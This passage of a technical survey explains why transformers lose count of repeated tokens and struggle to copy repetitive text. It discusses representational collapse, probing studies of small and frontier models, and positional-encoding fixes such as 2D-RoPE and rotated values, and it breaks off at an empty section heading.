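Suppose a transformer has no positional encodings and no causal mask, and its input consists of $n_0$ zeros and $n_1$ ones. All zeros start with the same vector, and so do all ones. If a token of type $a$ gives the score $s_{a0}$ to every zero and $s_{a1}$ to every one, its total attention weight on the ones is

$$\frac{n_1e^{s_{a1}}}{n_0e^{s_{a0}}+n_1e^{s_{a1}}}=\frac{1}{1+(n_0/n_1)\,e^{s_{a0}-s_{a1}}}.$$

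This formula depends on the counts only through their ratio. So after the first layer, all zeros still share one vector, all ones share another, and inputs with the same ratio produce the same two vectors. The skip connection, normalisation and MLP act on each token separately, so they don't change this, and the same argument applies to every later layer.

Barbero and colleagues use this to prove that such a model can't count. The inputs "10" and "1100" produce exactly the same final vector, whatever the model's weights and depth, although the second has twice as many ones. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, point out that the same happens with any sequence, because writing it twice doubles every count without changing the output. The model can still report proportions, for example that half the digits are ones.

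A causal mask can give the last tokens of "10" and "1100" different vectors, but only from the second layer on. With uniform attention and no skip connection, the first layer turns "10" into 1, 1/2 and "1100" into 1, 1, 2/3, 1/2, so both still end in 1/2. The second layer averages these values, giving 0.75 for the last token of "10" and 0.79 for the last token of "1100". The mask doesn't help distinguish runs of one repeated token by length, because their vectors are all equal at every layer.

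### Counting with a start token

A start token solves the problem for repeated tokens too. If the start token has value 1 and the $n$ other tokens have value 0, a head with uniform attention outputs $1/(n+1)$, the start token's share of the attention. The output is 1/3 for "10" and 1/5 for "1100".

To count only the ones, the head can give the start token and every one a score of $T$, and every zero a score of 0. The start token's share is then

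$$\frac{e^T}{(n_1+1)\,e^T+n_0}=\frac{1}{n_1+1+n_0e^{-T}}.$$

Each zero counts as $e^{-T}$ of a one. With 1,000 zeros, the count is too high by 6.7 if $T$ is 5, but only by 0.05 if $T$ is 10. To keep the error below one half with $n_0$ zeros, $T$ must exceed $\ln(2n_0)$, so the scores must grow with the logarithm of the text's length. Yehudai and colleagues describe a similar method in which the last token attends only to tokens identical to itself. If that token occurs $c$ times, each occurrence gets $1/c$ of the attention.

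An MLP then has to turn $1/c$ into $c$. With one hidden layer of ReLU units, an MLP computes a function made of straight pieces, and the number of pieces is at most one more than the number of units. Yehudai and colleagues state that the number of units must grow in proportion to the largest count $n$. This is true if the output must equal $c$ exactly, because a straight line meets the curve $1/x$ at most twice. But if the output only has to round to $c$, far fewer units are enough. A straight piece that joins the points for counts $a$ and $b$ overshoots the count $c$ between them by

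$$\frac{(c-a)(b-c)}{c}.$$

If the overshoot stays below 1, lowering the whole function by one half keeps every error below one half. A piece near $c$ can then span about $2\sqrt c$ counts, so about $\sqrt n$ pieces cover all counts up to $n$. For 10,000 items, that is about 100 pieces, whereas exact output needs at least 5,000. The function must also get steeper as $n$ grows.

### Why counting must eventually fail

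Barbero and colleagues show, as a corollary of their collapse theorem, that repeating the last token of a long enough sequence does not change the stored final vector. The model then gives the same count with and without the extra token, so at least one of the two answers is wrong.

The corollary relies on the theorem's assumption that positional effects fade with distance, and it doesn't give the length at which the failure occurs. That length depends on the weights and on how the model represents the count. In the averaging example, changing the representation moved the first rounding collision in bf16 from 18 items to 189. The corollary also applies only to an answer taken directly from one final vector. A model that writes out intermediate steps adds tokens to its own input, so each step begins from a new sequence.

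For a run of one repeated token inside a fixed question, counting fails even without rounding. The theorem of Pasten and colleagues implies that the final vectors approach a limit as the run grows. Unless that limit produces an exact tie between two answers, the model gives the same most likely first digit for every sufficiently long run. But the correct first digit keeps cycling from 1 to 9 as the count rises, so the model must be wrong at infinitely many lengths.

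### Vector size and vocabulary size

Yehudai and colleagues ask whether counting also becomes harder as the vocabulary grows. Let $m$ be the number of different items and $d$ the dimension of a token vector. If $d$ is at least $m$, each item can have its own coordinate. Uniform attention then computes every item's share of the sequence at once, and an MLP can read off the share of the item being counted.

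If $m$ is larger than $d$, the items' vectors can't all be perpendicular. Suppose $d$ is 2 and the items a, b and c have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Reading the count of a from the first coordinate counts every c as 0.6 of an a. Yehudai and colleagues prove that if $m$ is at least $2d$, this method has an error of order $\sqrt n$ on some inputs of length $n$. Attending only to identical tokens avoids the problem and requires only that $d$ exceed roughly the logarithm of $m$.

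A more general theorem covers any transformer with $L$ layers of $H$ heads. It assumes that token vectors have length at most $R$, that value matrices stretch vectors by a factor of at most $K_1$, and that the MLPs have Lipschitz constants of at most $K_2$. For some sequence of $N+1$ tokens, the error in the count is then at least

$$\frac N2-\frac{(HK_1K_2)^L\,R}{m^{1/d}-1}.$$

The proof takes the two items whose vectors are closest and compares $N$ copies of one with $N$ copies of the other, each followed by the same final token. The correct counts differ by $N$, but the inputs are close together. A volume argument shows that the distance between the two closest vectors is at most $2R/(m^{1/d}-1)$.

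The quantity $m^{1/d}$ increases with the vocabulary size $m$, although Yehudai and colleagues write that it approaches 1. It approaches 1 as the vector dimension $d$ grows, which weakens the bound. For a vocabulary of 128,000 and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the volume argument shows only that the closest two vectors are at most about 700$R$ apart, but any two vectors of length at most $R$ are already within 2$R$ of each other. The argument adds information only if $m$ exceeds $2^d$, so it doesn't show that counting becomes difficult once $m$ exceeds $d$. For smaller vocabularies, the theorem mainly reflects that a network with bounded weights can't output arbitrarily large numbers. Language models avoid that limit by writing numbers as digits.

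Yehudai and colleagues have a stricter result for a single layer that must find how often the most frequent item occurs. If neither half of a list contains a repetition, the highest count is 2 when the halves share an item and 1 when they don't. All information about the first half that reaches the last token must pass through the heads, which can carry about $dHp$ bits if each number has $p$ bits. This product must therefore grow at least in proportion to the smaller of $m$ and $n$. With 32 heads, 16 bits and $d$ = 4,096, the product is about 2 million, so even one layer of that size has considerable room. The argument doesn't extend to several layers.

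Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with vectors of 16 to 64 numbers to count every item in sequences of 50 to 200 tokens. Errors rose with the size of the vocabulary until the models did no better than guessing the average count. Longer vectors, more layers and more heads all delayed this. The abstract describes a sharp threshold at $m=d$, but the paper describes its results as a steady decline. A larger vocabulary also made each item occur less often, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of crowded vectors.

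They also asked four existing models to count without intermediate steps. Accuracy fell sharply with length in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Qwen2.5 3B and Phi-3.5 Mini, whose training included more code, mathematics or synthetic logic problems, did much better but also got worse with length. Yehudai and colleagues see the remaining decline as a limit of the architecture. But training made a large difference among models of similar size, so the weaker models were probably failing well before any such limit.

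### Gemini 1.5 and the answer 100

In 2024, Barbero and colleagues tested counting in Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's most capable models. They used four tasks with inputs of increasing length:

- adding up 1 + 1 + … + 1,
- counting the ones in a run of ones,
- counting the ones in a random string where each digit was a one with probability 0.7, and
- counting how often a given word occurred in a sentence.

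The prompts asked for the answer alone, step-by-step reasoning, or step-by-step reasoning after a few worked examples. The worked examples for addition split the sum into groups of five.

Errors grew rapidly with input length, and 100 was by far the most common answer. On the first two tasks, the error was therefore relatively small for inputs of about 100 items, where 100 was nearly right. On the third task, the error did not dip there, because a random string of 100 digits contained only about 70 ones. Gemma 7B, tested on the first three tasks, seemed even less accurate.

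Barbero and colleagues suggest that Gemini estimated the size of the input and gave a familiar number instead of counting. This would fit representational collapse, because a model that can't distinguish 100 items from 130 must give the same answer for both. But they measured the convergence of vectors only in Gemma 7B. Gemini's answers alone don't show whether its final vectors no longer encoded the count, whether the model failed to use a count they did encode, or whether it made mistakes while grouping the items.

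If the information is lost, no change to the output layer can restore it. If the information is present but unused, a different readout or more training could help. If a step-by-step procedure fails, the model may have skipped or repeated an item even though every vector it computed was distinct. Studies from 2026 provide evidence for all three possibilities, though it is weakest for lost information.

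### Small models that have the information but don't use it

In May 2026, Venkatesh gave five small models lists of ten words. Each model gave the same answer in all ten runs of a prompt, so the table shows the answers themselves.

| List | Correct | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten apples, with spaces | 10 | 8 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
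| Ten apples, with commas | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Nine apples and a banana, with spaces | 9 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Ten different words, with spaces | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten different words, with commas | 10 | 14 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The paper contradicts itself about Qwen2.5 1.5B, since a later passage reports that commas did not help the model. The smallest Llama model counted ten repeated 1s or 0s correctly but answered 8 for ten repetitions of "apple", "cat" or "the", so repetition alone doesn't explain its errors.

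Venkatesh trained probes to predict the true count from the last token's vector, using lists of 3 to 15 repeated words, and tested each length with a probe fitted to the other twelve lengths. At the layers where the wrong answer became established, the probes explained 95 to nearly 100 per cent of the variation in the true count.

The vectors must have differed between ten and eleven apples, so they had not collapsed, even if the probes detected only the last token's position and therefore the length of the list. That position would also have been enough to answer the question.

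To find where the wrong answer came from, Venkatesh multiplied intermediate vectors by the output matrix, as if they were final vectors, and checked which number scored highest. In Llama 3.2 1B, the top-scoring number was 12 before the MLP of layer 14 and 8 after it, for every list length tested from 8 to 15. The number was therefore already wrong before the MLP for every list except the one with twelve words, although Venkatesh describes the MLP as overwriting a correctly encoded count. The probe could recover the count, but even before this MLP the count was in a form that the output matrix did not use.

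Removing the MLP's output did not repair the answers:

| Words in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Answer without the MLP's output | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |

The evidence is stronger for Llama 3.2 3B, which normally answered 14 for ten, eleven or twelve apples. Venkatesh replaced the output of a late MLP with its average output over lists of different words. The answers then became 11, 11 and 13, which suggests this MLP was a major cause of the fixed answer.

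### Different models make different errors

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. They found several distinct patterns of error, which suggests that the models don't all lose the count for the same reason. The table's last column shows how often a probe recovered the true count when the model's answer was wrong.

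| Model | Accuracy, common words | Accuracy, random strings | Even minus odd lengths, points | Wrong answers that were too low | True count recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58% | 77% | 36 | 75% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | 40 | 46% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 93% | 10 | 11% | 86% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 45% | 70% | 39 | 92% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | 24 | 94% | 90% |
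| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | 5 | 95% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | −24 | 99% | 96% |

The even-minus-odd column compares accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items with accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15. On common words, Qwen2.5 32B was right every time for 10 items but only 5 per cent of the time for 11, often answering 12 instead. An average that gets less precise with length would not produce errors that depend on whether the count is odd. Random strings were also easier than common words for every model, although they took about four times as many tokens. If the number of tokens caused the errors, one would expect random strings to be harder.

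A probe trained on shuffled counts was right only about 7 per cent of the time, so the recovery rates are far above chance. But longer lists made longer prompts, as in Venkatesh's experiment, so the probes may have detected prompt length rather than the count.

Ait Hou and colleagues then tried to correct errors on odd lengths by reversing and halving the output of a late MLP. This fixed 20 to 25 per cent of the errors in two Qwen models but only about 6 per cent in Gemma 2 27B, which makes a similar kind of error, so a shared pattern of errors doesn't imply a shared cause. Across the full set of lists for Qwen2.5 32B, the change corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

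Training also affects the pattern. In Qwen2.5 32B, the gap between even and odd lengths on common words was 47 points before instruction tuning and 77 points after. The increase is hard to attribute to the architecture, which instruction tuning doesn't change.

### How far recent models can count

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, first posted in May 2026, reports the most extensive test. The researchers asked a model how many times "a" occurs in a sequence such as "a, a, a", which started with one item and grew by one at a time. The *counting capacity* is the length at which exact answers stop being the majority. The researchers found it by fitting two accuracy rates to all the answers, one above 50% for shorter sequences and one below 50% for longer ones.

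They tested 205 models, some both with and without reasoning, for a total of 296 measurements. In every measurement with a clear result, the model lost count before the scan reached its limit of 3,000 items. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Across release years, the median rose by a factor of 1.6, while context windows grew about 80-fold. The table shows some of the newest models, with the older o3 for comparison.

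| Model | Counting capacity | Range in five repeated scans |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 | 348–370 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 317 | 328–341 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 209–216 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 159–179 |
| o3 | 103 | 101–103 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 | 96–114 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89–100 |

These scans started just below the expected limit. Scans of Gemini 3.7 Flash that started much earlier gave capacities from 290 to 394, so small differences between models mean little. The results also don't show how far these models' successors can count.

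In the repeated scans, accuracy typically fell abruptly, from 80 to 20 per cent within about a tenth of the capacity. The limit depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the list, so the drop may not mark the point where neighbouring counts round to the same vector. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. Across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the list, differences between models accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in capacity, measured on a logarithmic scale.

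### Evidence that part of the count is lost

The researchers also looked for the count inside six open-weight models. For counts that a model handled reliably, a probe on the last token's vector gave the exact count 69 to 96 per cent of the time in early layers. Its accuracy was 20 to 50 percentage points lower in the last layer. Beyond the model's capacity, the probe's estimate in early layers still rose with the true count, though more slowly, while its estimate in the last layer fell as the true count rose.

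The researchers had fitted these probes only to shorter lists, so this may not be a partial loss of information. Ait Hou and colleagues found that such probes can fail on longer lists even when the count remains readable. A probe fitted to lists of 3 to 10 items predicted about 10 for every list of 11 to 15. When they fitted the probe to the longer lists too, leaving out only one length at a time, it recovered most of the omitted counts from 11 to 14. A falling reading beyond the fitted range may therefore mean only that the model represents the count along a curve instead of a straight line.

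*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that counts become harder to distinguish. The researchers scattered up to 20 short records about cities through long texts and asked how many there were. At the end of each record, they tested how well the model's vector encoded the number of records so far. In Qwen3-8B, a regression on these vectors explained 91 per cent of the variation in that number. But assigning each vector to the count with the nearest average vector gave the right count only 46 per cent of the time. A probe can thus track a count closely on average without reliably distinguishing neighbouring values.

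Shan and colleagues also found that the average vectors for neighbouring counts moved closer together as the number of records grew. The collapse theory predicts a change in this direction, although the vectors are far from equal and the texts don't consist of one repeated token. Without step-by-step reasoning, median accuracy across 12 groups of models fell from 100 per cent for 3 records to 30 per cent for 10 and zero for 20, even in texts of only 1,000 tokens.

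Other results fit the theory less well. Repeating one token should be the worst case for collapse, but the six open-weight models did worse on mixed lists, where they had to count one item among others. Their accuracy there was 10 to 48 per cent, at counts well within their capacity for repeated items. In mixed lists, the count also differs from the position, and probes found the number of target items and the total length along nearly perpendicular directions. These models therefore represent count separately from position. In three of the six, the probe recovered the exact count more often than the model answered correctly, which again suggests that the models hold information they don't use.

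Changing the probed coordinate of the last token hardly ever changed the answer. Shifting the count in the vectors of all the list items, about halfway through the network, changed it in three of the six models. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the vectors of the last 8 to 12 items with those from a list of a different length. The model should then continue from the other list's count, and gpt-oss-20b did so exactly in 10 of 13 cases. The count the model uses therefore seems to be stored in the items' vectors until the middle layers. A probe can also find a copy of the count at the last token, but that copy has little influence on the answer.

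### Counting step by step

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they don't have to extract the whole count from the list at once. Shan and colleagues found that this raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the group of models. The models listed the records one by one, and some attention heads focused on the next record each time. In Qwen3-8B, the vectors at successive entries of the written list were much easier to tell apart, and 98 per cent of them were closest to the right average.

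Ait Hou and colleagues saw a similar effect when they told three models to write out the items before giving the number. Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B then answered at least 98 per cent of the prompts correctly, and OLMo 2 32B reached 100 per cent on even lengths and 97 per cent on odd ones.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* compares 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. For long rows of identical items, the median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Individual models gained or lost a great deal. The paper's explanation is that a model can't tell from a note such as "40 so far" where in a row of identical letters to resume counting. When the items are records about different cities, the model can use the names to find its place. On a task with named objects that changed places, reasoning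 raised the length models could handle by a median factor of 4.6.

Step-by-step counting can also fail when the items are distinct, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. Shan and colleagues estimate that if a model misses each of $N$ records with probability $\gamma$, its accuracy is about $(1-\gamma)^N$. With an error rate of 1 per cent per record, a model would count 20 records correctly 82 per cent of the time. The small model Gemma 4 E4B always counted five records correctly in texts of 1,000 tokens. In texts of 20,000 tokens it was right 43 per cent of the time, which by this formula implies an error rate of about 15 per cent per record. Yehudai and colleagues saw Gemma 2 lose its place when counting step by step and insert items that weren't in the list.

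Gemini 3.7 Flash made an error that is difficult to explain by lost information. Its count was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 wrong answers beyond its capacity, and the error was still common when it had to write the number in words. When it had to give only the last digit of the count, it was right in 233 of 240 tests on lists of up to 479 items. A model that couldn't distinguish neighbouring counts would get the last digit right only about a tenth of the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically wrote about 1,800 tokens of reasoning before each answer, so it may have dropped the hundred in those steps.

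## What the theory predicts about copying, and what models do

Copying seems easier than counting because a model can return to the source at every step instead of extracting the whole text from one vector. But it still has to determine which token to copy next and when to stop, and both are difficult when the text repeats itself. One possible reason is representational collapse. Another is that models find their place in the source by matching the words they have just written, which fails when the same words occur more than once.

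### The last digit and the first digit

In 2024, Barbero and colleagues tested whether Gemini 1.5 could copy a single digit from a long sequence. When asked for the last digit of a run of 1s ending in a 0, Gemini began to answer 1 instead of 0 at a length of about 300 digits. It did considerably better when asked for the first digit of a sequence that began with a 0 followed by 1s.

In these tests, Gemini had to distinguish two sequences of equal length that differ in one digit. The theorem of Pasten and colleagues covers this case, but the theorem about repeating the last token does not. For any fixed model, changing one digit out of $n$ has less and less effect as $n$ grows. This holds for the first digit as well as the last, so their theorem predicts that both tasks eventually fail, but not that one fails sooner.

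Barbero and colleagues attribute the difference to over-squashing, because the first digit has more paths to the final vector than the last one. The comparison tests that prediction, but researchers later measured strong influence at both ends of a text, so there is little reason to expect trouble with the last digit in particular.

Two changes to the prompt improved Gemini's answers. The first added a hint that the digit was "not necessarily a 1". The hint may have helped Gemini find the 0, which would mean the information had not been lost, or it may only have made Gemini more likely to answer 0, which was always the correct answer. The second change replaced the run of 1s with alternating 1s and 0s, which tests whether repeating a token is especially harmful. It also made 0 a more plausible guess, since half the digits were 0s.

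### Copying by matching context

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described *induction heads*, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current context and retrieve the token that followed it. A model can copy text this way without knowing any positions. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jelassi and colleagues used this idea in 2024 to prove that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings by matching the last few tokens, provided no sequence of that many tokens occurs twice in the source.

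Suppose the source is "abcabd" and the model has copied "abcab". The last two letters, "ab", occur twice in the source, followed once by c and once by d, so matching them doesn't determine the next letter. Matching three letters does, because "cab" occurs only once.

In a run of 100 a's, no such extension helps for long. A context of ten a's occurs at 91 places in the source. The next token is another a at the first 90 and the end-of-source marker at the last. A model that gives all matches equal weight therefore copies every letter correctly but doesn't stop.

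This failure can occur without any loss of information, even when all the token vectors are distinct and the arithmetic is exact. The context-matching explanation also predicts errors that representational collapse does not. Any passage that occurs twice can cause a mistake, even in a short text made of many different tokens, if the passage is longer than the context the model compares.

### Repeated passages in frontier models

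In June 2026, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus on three kinds of data:

- Recursive strings, which the researchers built by repeatedly writing a string, a random digit and the same string again. For example, 0 can become 010, then 0101010, then 010101000101010.
- Unbalanced strings of a's and b's, in which each letter was an a with probability 0.95.
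- Lists of 200 to 500 measurements from simulated physical signals that repeated every 2 to 10 values, which the models had to rewrite as Python lists.

The recursive and unbalanced strings were 128 to about 4,000 symbols long, with 50 strings of each kind in each of five length ranges. The researchers chose symbols that each model's tokenizer treats as single tokens, so merged digits can't explain the errors. They used a low thinking setting for Gemini and switched thinking off for DeepSeek and Qwen.

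All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, although every input fitted easily into their context windows. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50 per cent.

A further experiment with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus kept the length at 1,000 letters and varied only how repetitive the text was. The researchers repeated a block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 letters, then switched each letter (a to b, or b to a) with some probability. With four-letter blocks, a 2 per cent probability leaves about 92 per cent of the blocks intact, and a 25 per cent probability leaves about 32 per cent. All three models copied less accurately when more blocks were intact.

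The models did worse on strings with fewer altered letters, as context matching predicts, because intact blocks provide many equally good matches. If each alteration were an independent chance to make a mistake, those strings would have been easier, so the number of alterations can't explain the result. Neither can length. The collapse theorem does not apply directly, because the strings contain repeated blocks rather than a single repeated token.

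### Copying by position

A model could avoid ambiguous matches by using positions. If the source has $n$ tokens and $b$ tokens separate it from the copy, the next token to fetch is always $n+b-1$ places back. With $b=3$, that distance is 102 for a source of 100 tokens and 202 for a source of 200.

RoPE makes it easy for a head to attend to a fixed distance, but in copying the distance depends on the length of the source. Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer cannot copy all binary strings of up to five digits if its positional encoding depends only on distance, as RoPE does. They also prove that two layers with RoPE are enough to copy every binary string up to some maximum length, which grows almost quadratically with their limit on the size of the weights. Standard transformers can therefore represent a method that handles repetition, and Wen and colleagues conclude that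 training leads the models away from it.

Small trained models seem to use both position and context. Transformers trained on random binary strings of up to 100 digits copied such strings perfectly but did poorly on unbalanced ones. Training on unbalanced strings made them almost perfect on every type of string tested, but still not on longer strings.

In a two-layer RoPE model, some first-layer attention went to the markers around the source, which can indicate position, and some followed the diagonal pattern typical of induction heads. In a string that the model copied wrongly, the last layer attended to the correct token but also to wrong tokens nearby at regular intervals.

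To make copying by position easier, Wen and colleagues introduced 2D-RoPE, which gives each token a row and a column. A line break starts a new row and resets the column to zero. Half of each query and key rotates according to the row, and the other half according to the column. If the source and the copy are on consecutive lines, the next source token is always one row up and a fixed number of columns away, whatever the length of the source.

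One-layer models with 2D-RoPE, trained on strings of up to 100 digits, copied strings more than 1,000 times that length without error. The researchers also trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text and fine-tuned them on unbalanced strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table shows how often these language models copied a whole string correctly.

| Encoding and type of string | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
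|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, unbalanced | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0% | 0% |
| RoPE, recursive | 21.6% | 8.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 2D-RoPE, unbalanced | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 61.8% |
| 2D-RoPE, recursive | 100% | 98.1% | 92.6% | 87.3% |

At the shortest length, the RoPE model copied almost all unbalanced strings but only about a fifth of the recursive ones. Neither model was fine-tuned on recursive strings, but the 2D-RoPE model copied them all. This is good evidence that ambiguous matches cause errors even at lengths a model has learned to handle.

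The new encoding did not seem to harm other abilities. The 2D-RoPE model averaged 46.8 per cent on common-sense tests, compared with 45.9 per cent for the RoPE model. But 2D-RoPE depends on line breaks, and without them it works almost like ordinary RoPE. A variant that learns where rows begin still copied longer strings when an asterisk replaced the line break. If a passage has several lines, the distance in rows again depends on the passage's length, so the original difficulty could return.

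### Why a long run can prevent stopping

In October 2026, Guo and colleagues proved that for some transformers, a long enough run of one token makes correct copying impossible. In their task, the model receives a start marker, the source, an end marker and a copy marker, and must then write the source followed by a stop token. The same weights must work for every source of up to $N$ tokens.

The proof covers transformers of any width whose only information about position is a penalty on attention scores that depends on the distance between two tokens. The penalty must stop changing beyond some distance. These transformers include models with no positional encoding and models in which some heads attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. They include models with ALiBi only if each penalty is computed by adding a fixed amount to the previous one and rounding, because the rounded sum eventually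 stops growing.

The proof also assumes that the computer adds the softmax terms from left to right and rounds after every addition. Any repeated term then eventually stops changing the total, just as the running total of ones in bf16 never gets past 256. A $p$-bit number can take at most $2^p$ values, and adding the same term repeatedly never lowers the total, so the total must stop changing after at most $2^p$ additions.

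For a token far into a run, the proof divides the tokens it can see into three groups:

- The text before the run and the run's early tokens have fixed vectors, and their penalties have stopped changing.
- The tokens in the middle of the run have identical vectors and identical penalties, so each adds the same terms to the softmax sums.
- The nearest tokens also have identical vectors, and their distances from the current token are always the same.

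A longer run only adds tokens to the middle group. Once that group has $2^p$ tokens, adding more doesn't change the sums. This layer's output is then the same for every later token of the run, and the argument can be repeated at the next layer.

Let $m_l$ be the distance beyond which all penalties in layer $l$ are constant. In a model with $D$ layers, the output scores are exactly the same for all runs of at least

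$$\kappa=\sum_{l=1}^{D}\left(m_l+2^p\right)$$

tokens. Width does not appear in this formula. With 32 layers and no positional encoding, $\kappa$ is 8,192 for 8-bit numbers and about 2.1 million for 16-bit numbers. The real threshold can be much lower, since the running total of ones in bf16 stops after 256 additions and not after 65,536.

Suppose the source consists of $L$ copies of one letter, with $L-1\ge\kappa$. The model should write another letter after the first $L-1$ and stop after $L$, but its output scores are identical in the two cases. If it writes the last letter correctly, it therefore writes another, and keeps going until it reaches the end of its context window. This happens regardless of the text before the run, so even stating the number of letters in the prompt would not help.

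Copying must fail for large enough $N$ even if the model grows with $N$, as long as $\kappa$ grows more slowly than $N$. Unlike the collapse theorem, this result gives exact equality beyond a known length.

The equality comes from rounding when the numbers are added in one particular order. In exact arithmetic, the start marker's share of the attention would keep falling as the run grew, so the output could still depend on the length. A different order of addition can also avoid the problem. Adding 1,024 ones from left to right in bf16 gives 256, but adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on gives 1,024. Guo and colleagues leave open whether their argument extends to other orders.

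The result does not cover RoPE either, because RoPE scores keep changing with distance. It therefore says nothing directly about most current language models.

### Storing positions as remainders

Guo and colleagues also constructed a two-layer transformer that copies any string of up to $N$ tokens and stops correctly. It stores each token's position as a set of remainders.

Ordinary RoPE can't easily provide these positions in a run of identical tokens. It rotates queries and keys, which changes only the attention weights, and moving attention between identical value vectors doesn't change the head's output. The construction rotates the values instead, an idea that Su published in 2025. A head with period $q$ rotates the value of token $j$ backwards by $j$ steps, where one step is $360/q$ degrees. It then rotates the output for token $t$ forwards by $t$ steps. If token $t$ attends only to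 token $j$, the value has been rotated by $t-j$ steps in total, which gives the distance between the two tokens up to a multiple of $q$.

In the first layer, every source token attends to the start marker and every copied token attends to the copy marker, which gives each token its distance from that marker. The heads use prime numbers as periods. For example, dividing a distance of 7 by periods 2, 3 and 5 leaves remainders 1, 1 and 2. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders for these three periods uniquely identify any distance from 0 to 29, because 2 × 3 × 5 = 30.

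The second layer finds the next source token. After copying $k$ tokens, the model turns its stored remainders one step further, so that they describe distance $k+1$. It then compares them with those of every visible token. A token at distance $m$ gets a score proportional to

$$\sum_q\left[\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(m-k-1)}{q}\right)-1\right].$$

The score is 0 if all remainders match and negative otherwise. Here are some of the scores for a model that has copied seven tokens and needs the eighth.

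| Distance from the marker | Remainders for 2, 3, 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 2, 2 | −0.69 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 3 | −3.50 |
| 7 | 1, 1, 2 | −4.19 |
| 8 | 0, 2, 3 | 0 |
| 9 | 1, 0, 4 | −4.19 |
| 38 | 0, 2, 3 | 0 |

The model multiplies these scores by a factor large enough that all weights except the best one round to zero. The comparison doesn't use the tokens' content, so repetition can't cause a false match. But a source with a token at distance 38 would be too long for these periods, because that token has the same remainders as the eighth.

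The model uses the same rule to stop. If the source has 12 tokens, its end marker is at distance 13, with remainders 1, 1 and 3. After the twelfth copied token, the stored remainders are 0, 0 and 2. Advancing each remainder by one step gives 1, 1 and 3, so the model finds the end marker and outputs the stop token.

The construction needs few heads because products of primes grow quickly. The first six primes distinguish 30,030 distances. The number of heads grows like $\log N/\log\log N$ and the number of bits like $\log\log N$. However, the construction assumes that a simple counter outside the network gives every position its exact remainder for each period. The models in the impossibility proof have no such counter, so the two results differ in more than precision.

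### What trained models learned

To test whether training finds such a solution, Guo and colleagues trained transformers to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters, most of which contained long runs. The standard models had six layers. The model with rotated values had two layers and half the width, and used the periods 5, 7, 11 and 13. At each step, each model received the correct preceding letters. The table gives the share of strings near the maximum training length for which the model predicted every token correctly, including the stop token, averaged over three training runs.

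| Positional encoding | Random letters | Runs of about 100 letters | One repeated letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0% | 4.9% |
| Sine and cosine vectors | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| ALiBi variant with short windows | 100% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| RoPE | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| Rotated values | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The impossibility proof does not cover RoPE, the sine and cosine vectors, or ALiBi as computed in this experiment, but all three also did badly on one repeated letter. Rounding in the softmax sums may therefore not be the only cause of such failures. RoPE's accuracy also varied widely between training runs, which suggests that the task was hard to learn with RoPE rather than impossible.

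The model with rotated values also copied longer strings. From 2,008 to 5,000 letters, it averaged 98.0 per cent on random letters and more than 99 per cent on both strings with runs and strings of one repeated letter. Its periods can distinguish 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 distances. At 5,008 letters, accuracy fell to 0.35 per cent on random letters and 25 per cent on strings with runs, which is strong evidence that the model had learned to use the remainders. On one repeated letter at that length, the three trained models scored 73, 91 and 3 per cent. Confusing two positions in such a string can cause an error only if one of them is the end marker.

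As a control, the researchers applied the same periods to queries and keys in the first layer. This model copied none of the 2,000-letter strings completely, whereas the model with rotated values copied all of them. When the string was a single repeated letter, the control model got every letter right but never stopped in the right place.

The control may have learned little more than to repeat the previous letter. It predicted about 5 per cent of random letters correctly, close to the 4 per cent expected from guessing. On strings with runs of about 100 identical letters, it predicted 99 per cent correctly, which is what repeating the previous letter would achieve. These results show that this model was hard to train, but not that rotating queries and keys can't work.

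### Long runs in frontier models

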